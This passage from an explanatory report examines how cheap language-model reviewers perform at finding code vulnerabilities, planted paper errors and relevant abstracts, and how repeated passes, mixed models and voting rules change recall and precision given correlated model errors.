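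The models mostly gave both versions the same answer. GPT-5.2 flagged both functions in 82% of pairs. This isn't very surprising, because a vulnerable function and its repaired version share most of their text and differ in a few small edits, as *PatchCon* (2026) points out. The features that make code look dangerous, such as a raw memory copy or a length that comes from outside, are usually still there after the fix. A model can flag the faulty version just by noticing these features, but to clear the repaired one it has to work out whether the new check covers every dangerous case.

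*Trusting the Tool* (2026) supports this account. Its models made almost no mistakes about the structure of the code, so their errors were in judging what the code meant for security. Sometimes a function's safety depends on what the calling code allows through. Models can only guess on those pairs when they see the function alone, and Cichoń and Dmitruk didn't measure how well people do on them.

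Missing information is only part of the explanation. Cichoń and Dmitruk also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while reading. When the two versions of the code were similar in length, the classifier typically ranked the vulnerable one higher 78% of the time, while the written verdicts of the six models they compared were at or near chance. The classifier seems to rely largely on the kind of code that patches add, so it may not have learned much about vulnerabilities. But the activations evidently reflect some differences between versions that don't affect the models' answers.

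The problem was less severe in *RTLReviewBench*, the test on pairs of chip designs described earlier, where Claude Haiku 5.5 rarely misjudged either the buggy modules or the correct ones. The difference could come from the newer model or from the material reviewed.

### Ranking instead of deciding

A reviewer that is too weak to decide whether code is faulty can still help decide which code to read first. *Look Here, Then Decide* (De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Intern-Decision-4B, a classifier with about 4 billion parameters. It takes a function and a fixed question and returns a score for each permitted answer, without an explanation.

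The usual measure for such a classifier is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen vulnerable function scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In results from November 2026, Intern-Decision-4B reached 0.73 when the harmless functions were unrelated to the vulnerable ones, but only 0.56 when they were repaired versions of them. A 27-billion-parameter classifier did no better on the repaired versions.

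One of the pairs comes from cJSON, a library for reading JSON. A loop is meant to check that each character is a digit, but part of the condition always looks at the first character instead of the current one, so letters can get through. The fix changes one token. The classifier scored the faulty version 0.307 and the repaired one 0.294. If the pipeline had reported only functions that scored above 0.5, it would have missed this bug and 85% of the vulnerable functions in the test.

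De Wachter and colleagues therefore used the scores mainly to set the reading order, though some lists also had a low cut-off. Ordinary code first selects the candidates. It searches each project's history for fixes that added a check in one place but not in a similar place, and looks for risky patterns such as filling a fixed-size buffer using a length taken from the input. The classifier then ranks the candidates, and stronger coding agents and people start at the top and try to reproduce each bug.

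The search covered more than 4,000 open-source projects and produced 187 confirmed memory-safety findings. Each one caused a crash in a test program, which doesn't prove that an attacker could trigger it through the real software. The classifier made 4.4 decisions per second on a desktop computer that lists for $4,000–7,000.

It is less clear how much of this is due to the classifier. In the lists from the search itself, the top ten entries of each list contained 24 confirmed findings in total, 7.5 times as many as expected from a random order. But reviewers read those lists from the top, so bugs further down were less likely to be confirmed. The comparison also used only lists in which someone had found a bug.

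A cleaner test used 75 publicly known vulnerabilities from other projects. Ordinary code flagged only 29 of them, and limits on the length of the lists left 18 for the classifier to score, so most of the misses happened before this step. The classifier put 16 in the top 25 of their project's list, 1.4 times the roughly 11 expected from a random order. It seems to me that the 187 findings were due mostly to the code that chose the candidates and the agents and people who checked them, and that the classifier saved the checkers some reading.

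### What better instructions and context add

Cheap models may also do badly because they have too little information. In October 2026, Galea Curmi and Wilde tested this on a production codebase whose vulnerabilities weren't yet public (*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, 2026). Four models searched about 150 files under several conditions, twice each.

The minimal prompt was only a request for security vulnerabilities. The engineered prompt added a table of about 27 kinds of vulnerability, definitions of severity and advice on avoiding false alarms. A third condition also supplied a call graph (a map of which functions call which) and notes on where outside input enters and where the code does something risky with it. The first three columns of numbers show confirmed security findings per run. The last compares the third condition with the first after weighting each finding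 by severity, from 5 for critical to 2 for low.

| Model | Minimal prompt | Engineered prompt | Engineered prompt and call graph | Change in severity-weighted yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 | +86% |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 | +36% |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 | +20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 | +2% |

The weaker the model was to begin with, the more it gained overall. The engineered prompt helped all four models, but when the call graph was added to it, only Gemma found more vulnerabilities and the other three found fewer. The last column alone therefore makes the graph look more useful than it was. Adding the graph also raised the share of Gemma's reports that were false or unresolved from 21% to 33%.

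These figures are rough because they come from two runs on one codebase. GLM-5.1 found 29 vulnerabilities in one run with the graph and 55 in the other, so the size of its drop is very uncertain. Galea Curmi and Wilde also tested the graph on 21 known vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects, with the right file already chosen. Each model found one or two more with the graph than with the base harness. This is in the same direction as the main result, but the difference is small.

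A cheap model can also outperform a more expensive one. With the engineered prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 105.5 confirmed security findings per run, more than the older and more expensive GPT-5.5. Much of the evidence on small models comes from older models that current cheap models outperform.

### Which tasks suit a cheap reviewer

A cheap reviewer is best suited to tasks where the evidence is close together and a wrong answer does little harm. One example is looking for an unchecked copy in a single function, provided that a later stage tests the finding. Another is sorting a long list of candidates, since a mistake only delays the review of a bug.

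Cheap reviewers do worse when a bug depends on how distant pieces of code interact. Fort's scanner reliably detected only a handful of 15 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that AISLE had found earlier, and Fort expects it to miss many of the more complex logic bugs the company has found. When De Wachter and colleagues applied their method to smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), all 61 leads were false. They attribute this to the fact that real attacks on smart contracts span several functions.

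A cheap reviewer is also a poor choice for confirming that a fix works, or for any other job that depends on correctly recognising safe code. Before relying on one, it's worth running it several times on a few known bugs and their repaired versions. A reviewer that flags both versions may still be useful for suggesting where to look, but its findings need a check that doesn't depend on its judgement.

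## What repeated and mixed reviewers add

Because a model's findings can vary from run to run, a pipeline can raise recall by running the same reviewer several times, or running different models, and keeping the *union*, which is everything that at least one pass found. The union never has lower recall than any single pass, but it also includes the false findings from every pass.

### The arithmetic of extra passes

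Suppose a reviewer has a chance *p* of catching a particular fault in one pass, so it misses the fault with probability 1 − *p*. If the passes are independent, it misses the fault in all of *k* passes with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance that at least one pass catches it is therefore

recall after *k* passes = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

False findings follow the same rule. If one pass flags a given clean function with probability *f*, at least one of *k* passes flags it with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ, which is close to *k* times *f* when *f* is small. False findings therefore grow almost in proportion to the number of passes, while recall levels off as it approaches 100%.

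In the earlier example of 1,000 functions, 10 of them faulty, each pass catches half of the faulty functions and wrongly flags 3% of the clean ones. More passes would give these results:

| Passes | Faults found, of 10 | Clean functions flagged, of 990 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | about 30 | 14% |
| 2 | 7.5 | about 59 | 11% |
| 4 | 9.4 | about 114 | 8% |
| 8 | almost 10 | about 214 | 4% |

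The first pass finds one fault for every six false findings. The fourth adds only 0.6 of a fault on average and 27 false findings, about 43 per fault. Four passes may still be worthwhile if validation is cheap, because the orchestrator checks 123 functions instead of 1,000 and misses fewer than one fault in ten.

The formula assumes that every fault is equally hard to find, which is rarely true. Suppose the reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each of five easy faults and a 10% chance of catching each of five hard ones. One pass still finds five faults on average, but four passes find only 6.7, because they catch nearly all the easy faults and about a third of the hard ones. Whenever faults differ in difficulty, putting the average *p* into the formula overstates what extra passes will find.

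*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes the same effect in models that attempt a set of problems many times. On each problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, as the formula predicts. But if many problems have a tiny chance of success per attempt, the average over the set improves much more slowly, following a power law. Reducing the remaining shortfall by a fixed share then requires doubling the number of attempts, rather than adding a single attempt as under the formula.

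The formula can also overstate the number of false findings. If a reviewer flags the same 30 clean functions on every pass, four passes produce 30 false findings after the orchestrator merges duplicates, instead of the 114 the formula gives.

### Ten inexpensive models, four passes each

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, July 2026), from AISLE, the security company where Fort works, tested both repeated and mixed reviewers. Ten inexpensive models looked for 95 publicly listed vulnerabilities in old versions of eight open-source projects. Four, including OpenSSL and curl, are written in C, and the other four are web applications in PHP or JavaScript.

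AISLE's own system, also based on language models, originally found all 95 bugs. The test set therefore leaves out bugs that such systems can't find, so recall on it is probably higher than it would be on all the bugs in these projects. Everyone who wrote the paper worked at or was affiliated with AISLE, which sells this kind of system.

The models also had a lot of help locating the bugs. For each bug, the scanner gave the model one to seven files, including the faulty one, with a median total of 911 lines. A model could report up to five findings per pass. The findings then went through three successive reviews meant to weed out bad ones, and an arbiter made the final decision after reading the code and all three reviews.

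Each model made four passes with a security briefing on the code, which a model had written beforehand, and four without, for a total of 7,600 runs. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, judged the results without being told which model had produced them. A finding counted only if it identified the same code path, root cause, attack condition and impact as the known bug. The table shows how many of the 95 bugs each model found in at least one of four passes.

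| Model | Price per million input tokens | Found with briefing | Found without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00 | 65 | 65 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.09 | 62 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | 58 | 57 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $1.50 | 56 | 53 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | $0.04 | 52 | 48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | $0.14 | 50 | 49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.30 | 47 | 42 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | $0.20 | 46 | 47 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | $0.03 | 40 | 40 |
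| Mistral Small 4 | $0.15 | 38 | 36 |

The best result was 65 of 95 bugs, or 68%. With this sample size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 59% to 77%, so the ranking of models with similar scores is unreliable. Price was a weak guide to performance. For example, GPT-OSS-120b found only four fewer bugs than Gemini 3.5 Flash, which cost almost 40 times as much per input token.

### Why the real gain is smaller than the formula predicts

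Going from one pass to four added about 12 to 20 bugs per model. This is a large gain, but much smaller than it would be if the passes were independent and the bugs equally hard to find. The average model found about 34 of the 95 bugs (36%) in a single pass and about 50 in four, a gain of about 16. At 36% per pass, the formula predicts about 79 bugs after four passes, a gain of 45.

Much of the gap arises because some bugs are harder to find than others. With the briefing, all ten models found the same 21 bugs and all ten missed another 11. Extra passes add little for bugs like these, because one pass is almost always enough to find the first group and more passes don't find the second.

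Luck still mattered for many of the other bugs. In 62% of the cases where a model found a bug, it missed that bug in at least one of its four passes. Testing a reviewer with a single pass will therefore underestimate what it can find. The same is true outside AISLE's test set. In the study by Galea Curmi and Wilde, an average run recovered only 68–91% of what the same model found in two runs.

Simecek and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that accounts for each reviewer's strength and each bug's difficulty. It fitted much better when they allowed a reviewer's repeated passes on the same bug to be correlated. This suggests that each language model has its own blind spots, in addition to the bugs that are hard for every model. Running the same language model again doesn't remove these blind spots, but a different one may not share them.

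### Mixing models

One pass from each of the top four models in the table above would find 68 bugs on average, compared with the 65 found by four passes of Luna. This is weak evidence for mixing models, because the difference is only three bugs and Simecek and colleagues picked the four models using results from the same test.

Twelve passes split among three inexpensive models found 70 bugs for $66, while the four Luna passes found fewer for $128. Some of the advantage must come from having three times as many passes. No model made twelve passes under the same conditions, so the test can't separate the effect of mixing models from the effect of repeating passes. The comparison is still useful to someone choosing how to spend a fixed budget.

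An earlier AISLE study, which Simecek and colleagues cite, found a much larger difference. Reaching a set level of reliability cost about $41 with repeated passes of the strongest model and under $1 with a mixture of cheap ones. The savings evidently depend a lot on the bugs and the target.

The returns diminish quickly after that. The first four Luna passes found 65 bugs, and the other 76 passes, from all ten models, added 20. The forty passes with the briefing, four from each model, found 84 of these 85 bugs, so the forty passes without it added one.

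Other code shows a similar pattern. On the production codebase that Galea Curmi and Wilde tested, 24 model configurations together found 265 vulnerabilities. The best configuration found 60% of these, and 14% were each found by only one model. Adding models to the comparison can only lower the 60%, so that figure measures how much the models differ and doesn't estimate the best model's true recall.

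### How many extra findings come with them

Extra passes are less useful if they bury the real bugs under other findings. In *HoF-Bench*, after the reviews and the merging of duplicates across four passes, the models reported an average of 3.4 findings per known bug found when they worked without the briefing and 4.1 when they had it. That is a manageable number. Nobody checked the unmatched findings, so some of them may be real bugs too.

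The ratio would probably be worse in ordinary use, because every set of files in the test contained at least one known bug. The limit of five findings per pass also kept the totals down.

With the briefing, the ten models' total findings rose from 1,664 to 2,088, but their successes rose only from 493 to 514 out of a possible 950, which could be chance. However, the number of bugs that no model found fell from 16 to 11. A pipeline that already runs several models might therefore use the briefing on some passes and leave it out of others.

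More thorough reviewing of the findings had little effect on recall. Simecek and colleagues used the stored reviews to calculate that relying on the first review alone would have produced 974 successful finds across both conditions instead of 1,007. The full procedure removed 645 findings that one or two reviews would have kept. Of these, 70 correctly described the known bug, 28 partly did and the rest didn't match it. The extra reviews therefore left less for people to read but also removed some correct findings. Repeated review and arbitration made up most of the API cost.

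Repetition looks less useful in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, a June 2026 test by Tal, Kloos and colleagues. They work at Snyk, which sells a conventional code scanner, and used that scanner's 44 findings in ten small JavaScript projects as the answer key. Five configurations of Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 scanned each project five times.

When a Claude configuration found something on Snyk's list, it found it in all five runs 85% of the time. Half of the findings that weren't on the list appeared in only one run. Across the five configurations, a single run produced an average of about 71 unmatched findings in total, and the five runs together produced 161. The extra runs increased matched findings by at most 14%.

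An unmatched finding may still be real. In one project, all 25 Claude runs reported a database injection that Snyk's scanner did not, and Tal and colleagues think it is probably real. But a team that kept every finding from five runs would have more than twice as many unmatched findings to check and few additional matches.

The projects were tiny and many of the bugs were familiar types, so the models usually found a given bug every time or not at all. The scoring was also lenient, because a finding only had to name the right type of vulnerability in the project, whereas *HoF-Bench* required the root cause and code path to match. If one pass has probability *p* of catching a bug, a second pass adds *p*(1 − *p*). This gain is largest when *p* is 50% and close to zero when the bug is very easy or very hard, so repetition is most useful when a reviewer finds a bug often but not reliably.

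### Bugs that every model misses

The bugs that no model in *HoF-Bench* found were mostly in C. The table gives each language's results after four passes with the briefing.

| Language | Bugs | Median model | Best model | Missed by all ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 24 | 81% | 100% | 0 |
| PHP | 26 | 63% | 73% | 2 |
| C | 45 | 31% | 62% | 9 |

The different kinds of bug in the C projects don't fully explain the gap between languages. Among the 37 bugs in login and permission checks, the only broad type that occurred in all three languages, an average of 8.1 models found each JavaScript bug, 5.8 found each PHP bug and 3.0 found each C bug. Bugs were also harder to find in longer source files, even within C.

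Simecek and colleagues suggest that the reviewer can usually see in the assigned files where untrusted input enters the web applications. The C bugs tend to depend on state that builds up over many function calls, some in other files. The bugs that every model missed include subtle errors in how curl tracks whether it has checked a certificate. If the evidence lies outside the reviewer's files, another pass over the same files is unlikely to help.

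Another option is to give the reviewers different knowledge. *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system that derives 1,033 rules from the fixes for past vulnerabilities. Ordinary code narrows the search to places where a rule might apply, and a separate reviewer checks each place against that one rule. Across 14 programs, the system produced 2,933 findings after merging duplicates, and running the code gave evidence for 644 of them. The system can direct reviewers to a known mistake that nobody would have thought to ask about. But it looks only for recurring misuse visible at or near a single call, so it probably wouldn't catch C bugs that depend on many calls.

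### Errors planted in papers

Mixing models also raises recall on scientific papers. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, the June 2026 test with planted errors described earlier, ran six models in up to three harnesses on the same 24 papers. The table shows the share of planted errors that each combination caught.

| Model | Single prompt | 'coarse | OpenAIReview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60% | not run | 72% |
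| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54% | not run | 68% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 31% | 21% | 56% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 31% | 13% | 53% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 31% | 18% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 15% | 12% | 33% |

Every model caught more errors with OpenAIReview, which reads a paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary. DeepSeek V4 Flash caught roughly as many with it as the two expensive models did with a single prompt. The exception was mathematics, where GPT-5.5 caught 79% of the errors with a single prompt and 62% with OpenAIReview, although the test included only three mathematics papers. Reviewer3, a commercial system that does not disclose its model, caught 27% of all the errors.

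The six models in OpenAIReview together caught 83.3% of the errors, compared with 71.6% for GPT-5.5 alone. The gain of about 12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 15) is unlikely to be due to chance. But if the six models had missed errors independently, they would have caught more than 99%. The other five models together caught fewer than half of the errors that GPT-5.5 missed.

The researchers treat the gain as a sign that different models detect different errors. They didn't compare the six models with six passes of GPT-5.5, so some of the gain may come from having more attempts. Combining the models' reviews also produces many more comments to read. In their test on real conference papers, GPT-5.5 wrote an average of 19 comments per paper in OpenAIReview, and the six models together wrote about 77 before any merging. The planted-error test measured only recall, so it's unclear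 how many of the additional comments were worth reading.

The models differed somewhat in what they noticed. Claude commented more on surface details, while GPT-5.5 more often questioned claims and experiments. GPT-5.5 also commented on about six paragraphs per paper that no other model picked out, compared with fewer than one for Opus 4.7. A second expensive model may therefore add little to a group that already comments on most of the same paragraphs.

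More agents don't always find more errors. The system with one agent per section, coarse, did worse than a single prompt with each of the four models tested in both setups. The researchers attribute this to its short lists of comments, but on the real conference papers it averaged 18 comments per paper with DeepSeek V4 Flash, far more than the single prompt.

The scoring may be part of the reason. A comment counted only if it quoted the altered passage closely and explained the error, so broad criticism of a section would not count even if the altered passage had prompted it. The section agents may also have lacked information from the rest of the paper, or the final edit may have removed correct comments. The published results don't separate these explanations.

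### Four, seven or ten reviewers

Di Wu (2026), in *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?*, varied the number of reviewers. The test, run in May 2026, used 20 computer architecture papers from Wu's own conference submissions, so the human reviews were available for comparison. A program chose the reviewers from a pool of 200 descriptions, each combining a specialism with a reviewing style, and avoided picking the same style twice. Each reviewer read the paper separately and wrote 5–10 comments.

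With Claude Opus 4.7 in every role, four reviewers raised 72% of the human reviewers' concerns, seven raised 77% and ten raised 85%. If every reviewer had the same independent chance of raising each concern, the result for four implies that ten would have raised 96%.

The average number of comments per paper rose from 38 with four reviewers to 94 with ten, and the number that matched no human concern rose from 9 to 29. The six additional reviewers covered four or five more of the roughly 34 concerns that human reviewers raised per paper. Recall rose more between seven and ten reviewers than between four and seven, but this is weak evidence that the gains accelerate because the sample was only 20 papers.

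Merging similar ones reduced the 94 comments to about 29 groups. The program then ranked the groups by how many reviewers had contributed and how serious they thought the problem was. The top ten groups contained 56% of the concerns raised by humans that the reviewers had also caught, compared with 28% for ten groups chosen at random. An author can therefore get much of the benefit by reading only the top groups.

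Wu also compared three sizes of model, with ten reviewers each. Opus 4.7 matched 85% of the human concerns, the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6 matched 77%, and the much smaller Haiku 4.5 matched 83%. For each model, between 63% and 69% of the comments matched a human concern. Haiku's result is encouraging for the use of cheap reviewers, and the two-point gap between it and Opus could easily be chance.

However, these figures measure overlap with human reviewers' comments, which is a looser test than finding errors. Human reviewers also raise matters of taste and emphasis, and a comment that none of them made may still be right. Opus 4.7 did the matching, and it also gave credit for a related angle on the same concern. With 94 comments on one paper, some of those partial matches were probably generous.

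The misses do suggest a reason to vary the reviewers' instructions. Across the 20 papers, ten Opus reviewers missed 111 concerns that human reviewers had raised. According to the analysis, 92 of these were missed because no reviewer covered that angle. In the other 19 cases, a suitable reviewer had read the paper but not raised the concern. If that is right, running the same ten reviewers again would have recovered few of the missed concerns. The human reviewers had treated only six of the 111 as major.

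### Two models screening abstracts

Screening abstracts for a medical literature review is a useful comparison because the task is narrow and the right answers are known. A search returns far more papers than the review needs, so reviewers use the titles and abstracts to decide which to read in full. In *TiAb Review Plugin*, Kataoka, Banno and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,993 records from a search for animal studies of depression, 280 of them relevant. They ran the newer models between May and September 2026.

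They also combined two models, keeping a record if either one wanted to include it.

| Reviewer | Recall | Precision | Cost per 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93.6% | 61.6% | about $0.30 |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 92.9% | 49.1% | $1.87 |
| Either of those two | 95.4% | 48.4% | about $2.17 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash Preview | 96.1% | 53.4% | about $1.70 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite alone missed 18 relevant records. Adding GPT-5.6 recovered five of them but also added about 122 irrelevant records. The pair still missed 13 relevant records, but would have missed only one or two if the models had missed records independently.

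The single best model had higher recall and precision than the pair and cost less. Kataoka and colleagues describe the pair as the two cheapest models, but their price list includes several that cost less than GPT-5.6. One of these, Qwen3-235B, had slightly higher recall than either member of the pair and cost $0.07 per 1,000 records. A cheaper combination might have looked better, but they don't report one.

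A lower threshold for including records can also raise recall, without a second model. Each model gave every record a probability of being relevant, and the figures above count a record as included at 50% or more. Lowering that threshold to 5% raised the recall of another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 88.9% to 97.5% and cut its precision from 72% to 39%. Its recall was then higher than the pair's, at less than half the price, but it left more irrelevant records to read. Where a reviewer gives a score, it makes sense to try a lower threshold before paying for a second reviewer.

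## What agreement between reviewers is worth

A pipeline that runs several reviewers over the same material can keep all of their findings, or it can take a vote and keep only the findings that several reviewers made separately. Voting adds little cost, because the reviews are already done and the program only has to count. How well it filters out errors depends on whether the reviewers make different mistakes, and language models often make the same ones.

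### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose four reviewers independently check the 1,000 functions from the earlier example, and the program keeps a function only if at least two of them flag it. Each reviewer again flags half of the faulty functions and 3% of the clean ones. If a reviewer flags a function with probability *q*, the chance that it survives is

1 − (1 − *q*)⁴ − 4*q*(1 − *q*)³

This is 69% for a faulty function and about 0.5% for a clean one. Stricter and looser rules give these results:

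| Reviewers who must agree | Faults kept, of 10 | Clean functions kept, of 990 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 (the union) | 9.4 | about 114 | 8% |
| 2 of 4 | 6.9 | 5.1 | 57% |
| 3 of 4 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 97% |
| 4 of 4 | 0.6 | almost 0 | over 99% |

Requiring two of four reviewers to agree catches more faults and gives fewer false findings than using a single reviewer, which finds 5 faults and makes about 30 false findings. Requiring all four to agree rejects practically all the false findings, but also nearly all the real faults.

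A vote also tends to discard faults that are hard to find, because reviewers that each usually miss a fault will rarely catch it together. For example, four reviewers might each catch five easy faults 90% of the time and five hard ones 10% of the time. Keeping only the faults that at least two of them report would retain nearly all the easy faults, but an average of only 0.3 of the five hard faults.

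### When the reviewers make the same mistakes

The results in that table depend largely on the assumption that the reviewers are independent. Suppose instead that all four flag the same 30 clean functions, perhaps because those functions contain a memory copy that looks dangerous but is safe. Any vote, even a unanimous one, would then flag all 30. If the reviewers still catch faults independently, requiring two of four to agree gives a precision of 19% instead of 57%. If they also all catch the same five faults, voting gives the same result as a single reviewer and costs four times as much.

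Real reviewers probably share some of their false findings, but not all. If each reviewer makes 30 false findings and shares half of them with all the others, about 16 pass the two-of-four rule, and precision is about 30%.

A standard formula from survey statistics turns this overlap into an *effective number* of reviewers. Let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of two reviewers. It is 1 if they are wrong about exactly the same items, and 0 if one reviewer's errors give no information about the other's. Then *n* reviewers count as

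*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging *n* independent judgments divides the variance by *n*, but correlated judgments divide it only by this smaller number. Sharing half of the false findings, as above, gives a correlation of about 0.5 on the clean functions, so four reviewers count as 4 / 2.5 = 1.6. Adding more of them hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case.

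### How often models share errors

The largest measurement is in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, June 2025), which compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On another, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, against 13% for random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

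Some of this overlap comes from the questions, because many models will pick the same wrong option if it looks plausible. But review tasks also have plausible wrong answers, such as reporting a function as unsafe when a check elsewhere in the code makes it safe.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, September 2026) applied the formula to models that judged which of two answers was better. Ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21 and counted as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as 1.4. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, about the same as the best of them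 alone.

Using different providers didn't help much. Among the six frontier judges in the study, the correlation was 0.42 between judges from different providers and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company share more errors, but the difference was only 2 percentage points on one leaderboard and 7 on the other. Those figures are adjusted for accuracy and, where they had the data, for architecture and size.

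Mixing strong and weak models gave more independence. The correlation between a frontier judge and a small open-weight one was only 0.07, and adding five small judges to the six frontier ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. This did little to improve accuracy on the main test, where the mixed group's vote scored 91.5%, below the three frontier models from different providers. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed group did best, with 71% against 68%. A weak model's errors can differ from a strong model's simply because it makes more of them, so independence is useful only if the models are also accurate.

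The effective number can also mislead because it is based on an average. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues changed the answer key so that a subgroup of judges with a known bias was often wrong together. The majority became less reliable, but the measured correlation fell, so the effective number of judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0 out of ten.

### Votes against the best single model

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how shared errors affect a vote among models. In May 2026, nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer for each item. The nine models' votes were worth 2.2 independent votes. Their combined vote was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single model scored 71.8% and independent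 models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two similar data sets, the vote scored 2.5 and 6.5 points below the best model.

All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. Independent judges would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02%. Many items are ambiguous, which could explain some of the shared errors, but the effective number of independent judges rose only to 2.7 on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Kohli notes that the correlation may differ in code review, where the output has a different structure.

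*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result when it tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The comparison is a little unfair to voting, because some of the 15 models scored below 60%. The average model scored about 75%, so the vote was much better than a model picked at random. That matters to someone who has no labelled examples and can't tell which model is best. Manrique and colleagues also point out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the group "knows" the answers but voting can't recover them. This is weak evidence, because at least one of 15 random guessers choosing among four options would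 be right 98.7% of the time.

Even models of different kinds can make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied Jev and Perplexity's Decider, two classifiers that return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. They compared people's ratings of essays, dialogues and chatbot replies with ratings from the classifiers and three ordinary language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). They then examined each classifier's 84 most confident errors. The language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Combining the judges' ratings was never clearly more accurate than using the best single judge.

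The human raters may have followed conventions that the models weren't given. If so, the models made the same errors because they lacked the same information. Reviewers in a pipeline can have this problem too. If four of them see a function without the code that calls it, they may all report a missing check that the calling code performs. Replacing one of them with a different model won't help, because the new model won't see the calling code either.

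### Majority, unanimity and veto

*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, August 2025) compared voting rules directly. Models judged whether 500 proposed answers to very hard exam questions were correct, and only 13% of the answers were. Each row of the table combines five judgments, either from the same model or from five different ones.

| Judges | Precision, majority | Precision, unanimous | Recall, majority | Recall, unanimous |
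|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, five times | 14.5% | 15.8% | 90.8% | 81.5% |
| o3-mini, five times | 15.2% | 15.6% | 96.9% | 93.9% |
| o3, five times | 25.9% | 26.5% | 56.9% | 13.9% |
| Five different models | 18.0% | 25.0% | 90.8% | 32.3% |

Requiring unanimity instead of a majority raised precision by 0.4 to 7 percentage points and cut recall by 3 to 58 points. For o3, the stricter rule removed about three-quarters of the wrong answers that the majority had accepted, but also about three-quarters of the correct ones, so it worked about as well as discarding three-quarters of the accepted answers at random.

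Unanimity was more selective with five different models, removing 77% of the wrong answers and 64% of the correct ones. This suggests that different models add some independent evidence. But weaker models can make the vote less precise. The majority vote of the five had a precision of 18%, while o3 asked once had 22%. All of these models are old now, and judging exam answers differs from reviewing code, so the effect sizes may not carry over.

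Voting also can't correct a tendency that all the judges share. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models check comments on students' Python programs. The models typically accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones, and a majority vote rejected only 19.2% of the invalid ones. When any four models could veto a comment, the group rejected 30.9% of the invalid comments and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. The researchers needed human-labelled comments to find that four was the best number.

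For the same reason, the effect of requiring consensus depends on what the reviewers must agree on. *The End of Code Review* (2026) recommends requiring consensus among independent agents before approving a change. A single objection can then stop the change, which has the same effect as taking the union of the reviewers' findings. Requiring consensus before keeping a finding, however, discards a real bug if even one reviewer fails to report it.

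Most of any benefit from voting comes from the first few judges. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) had models rate the sentiment and toxicity of texts, and found that two judges were enough to reduce bias and more than three added little. Groups that varied other design settings as well as the model did better than groups that varied only the model. A pipeline may therefore benefit from varying the reviewers' instructions as well as the models.

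### Agreement about code

Voting looks better in Tal and colleagues' repeated scans of small JavaScript projects. The table shows the combined findings of all five Claude configurations.

| Runs that had to agree | Findings kept that match Snyk's list, of 158 | Other findings kept, of 161 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 158 | 161 |
| 3 of 5 | not reported | 57 |
| 5 of 5 | 134 | 22 |

Requiring all reviewers to agree would have removed 86% of the unmatched findings and only 15% of the matched ones. This is the expected pattern if many false findings are one-off mistakes.

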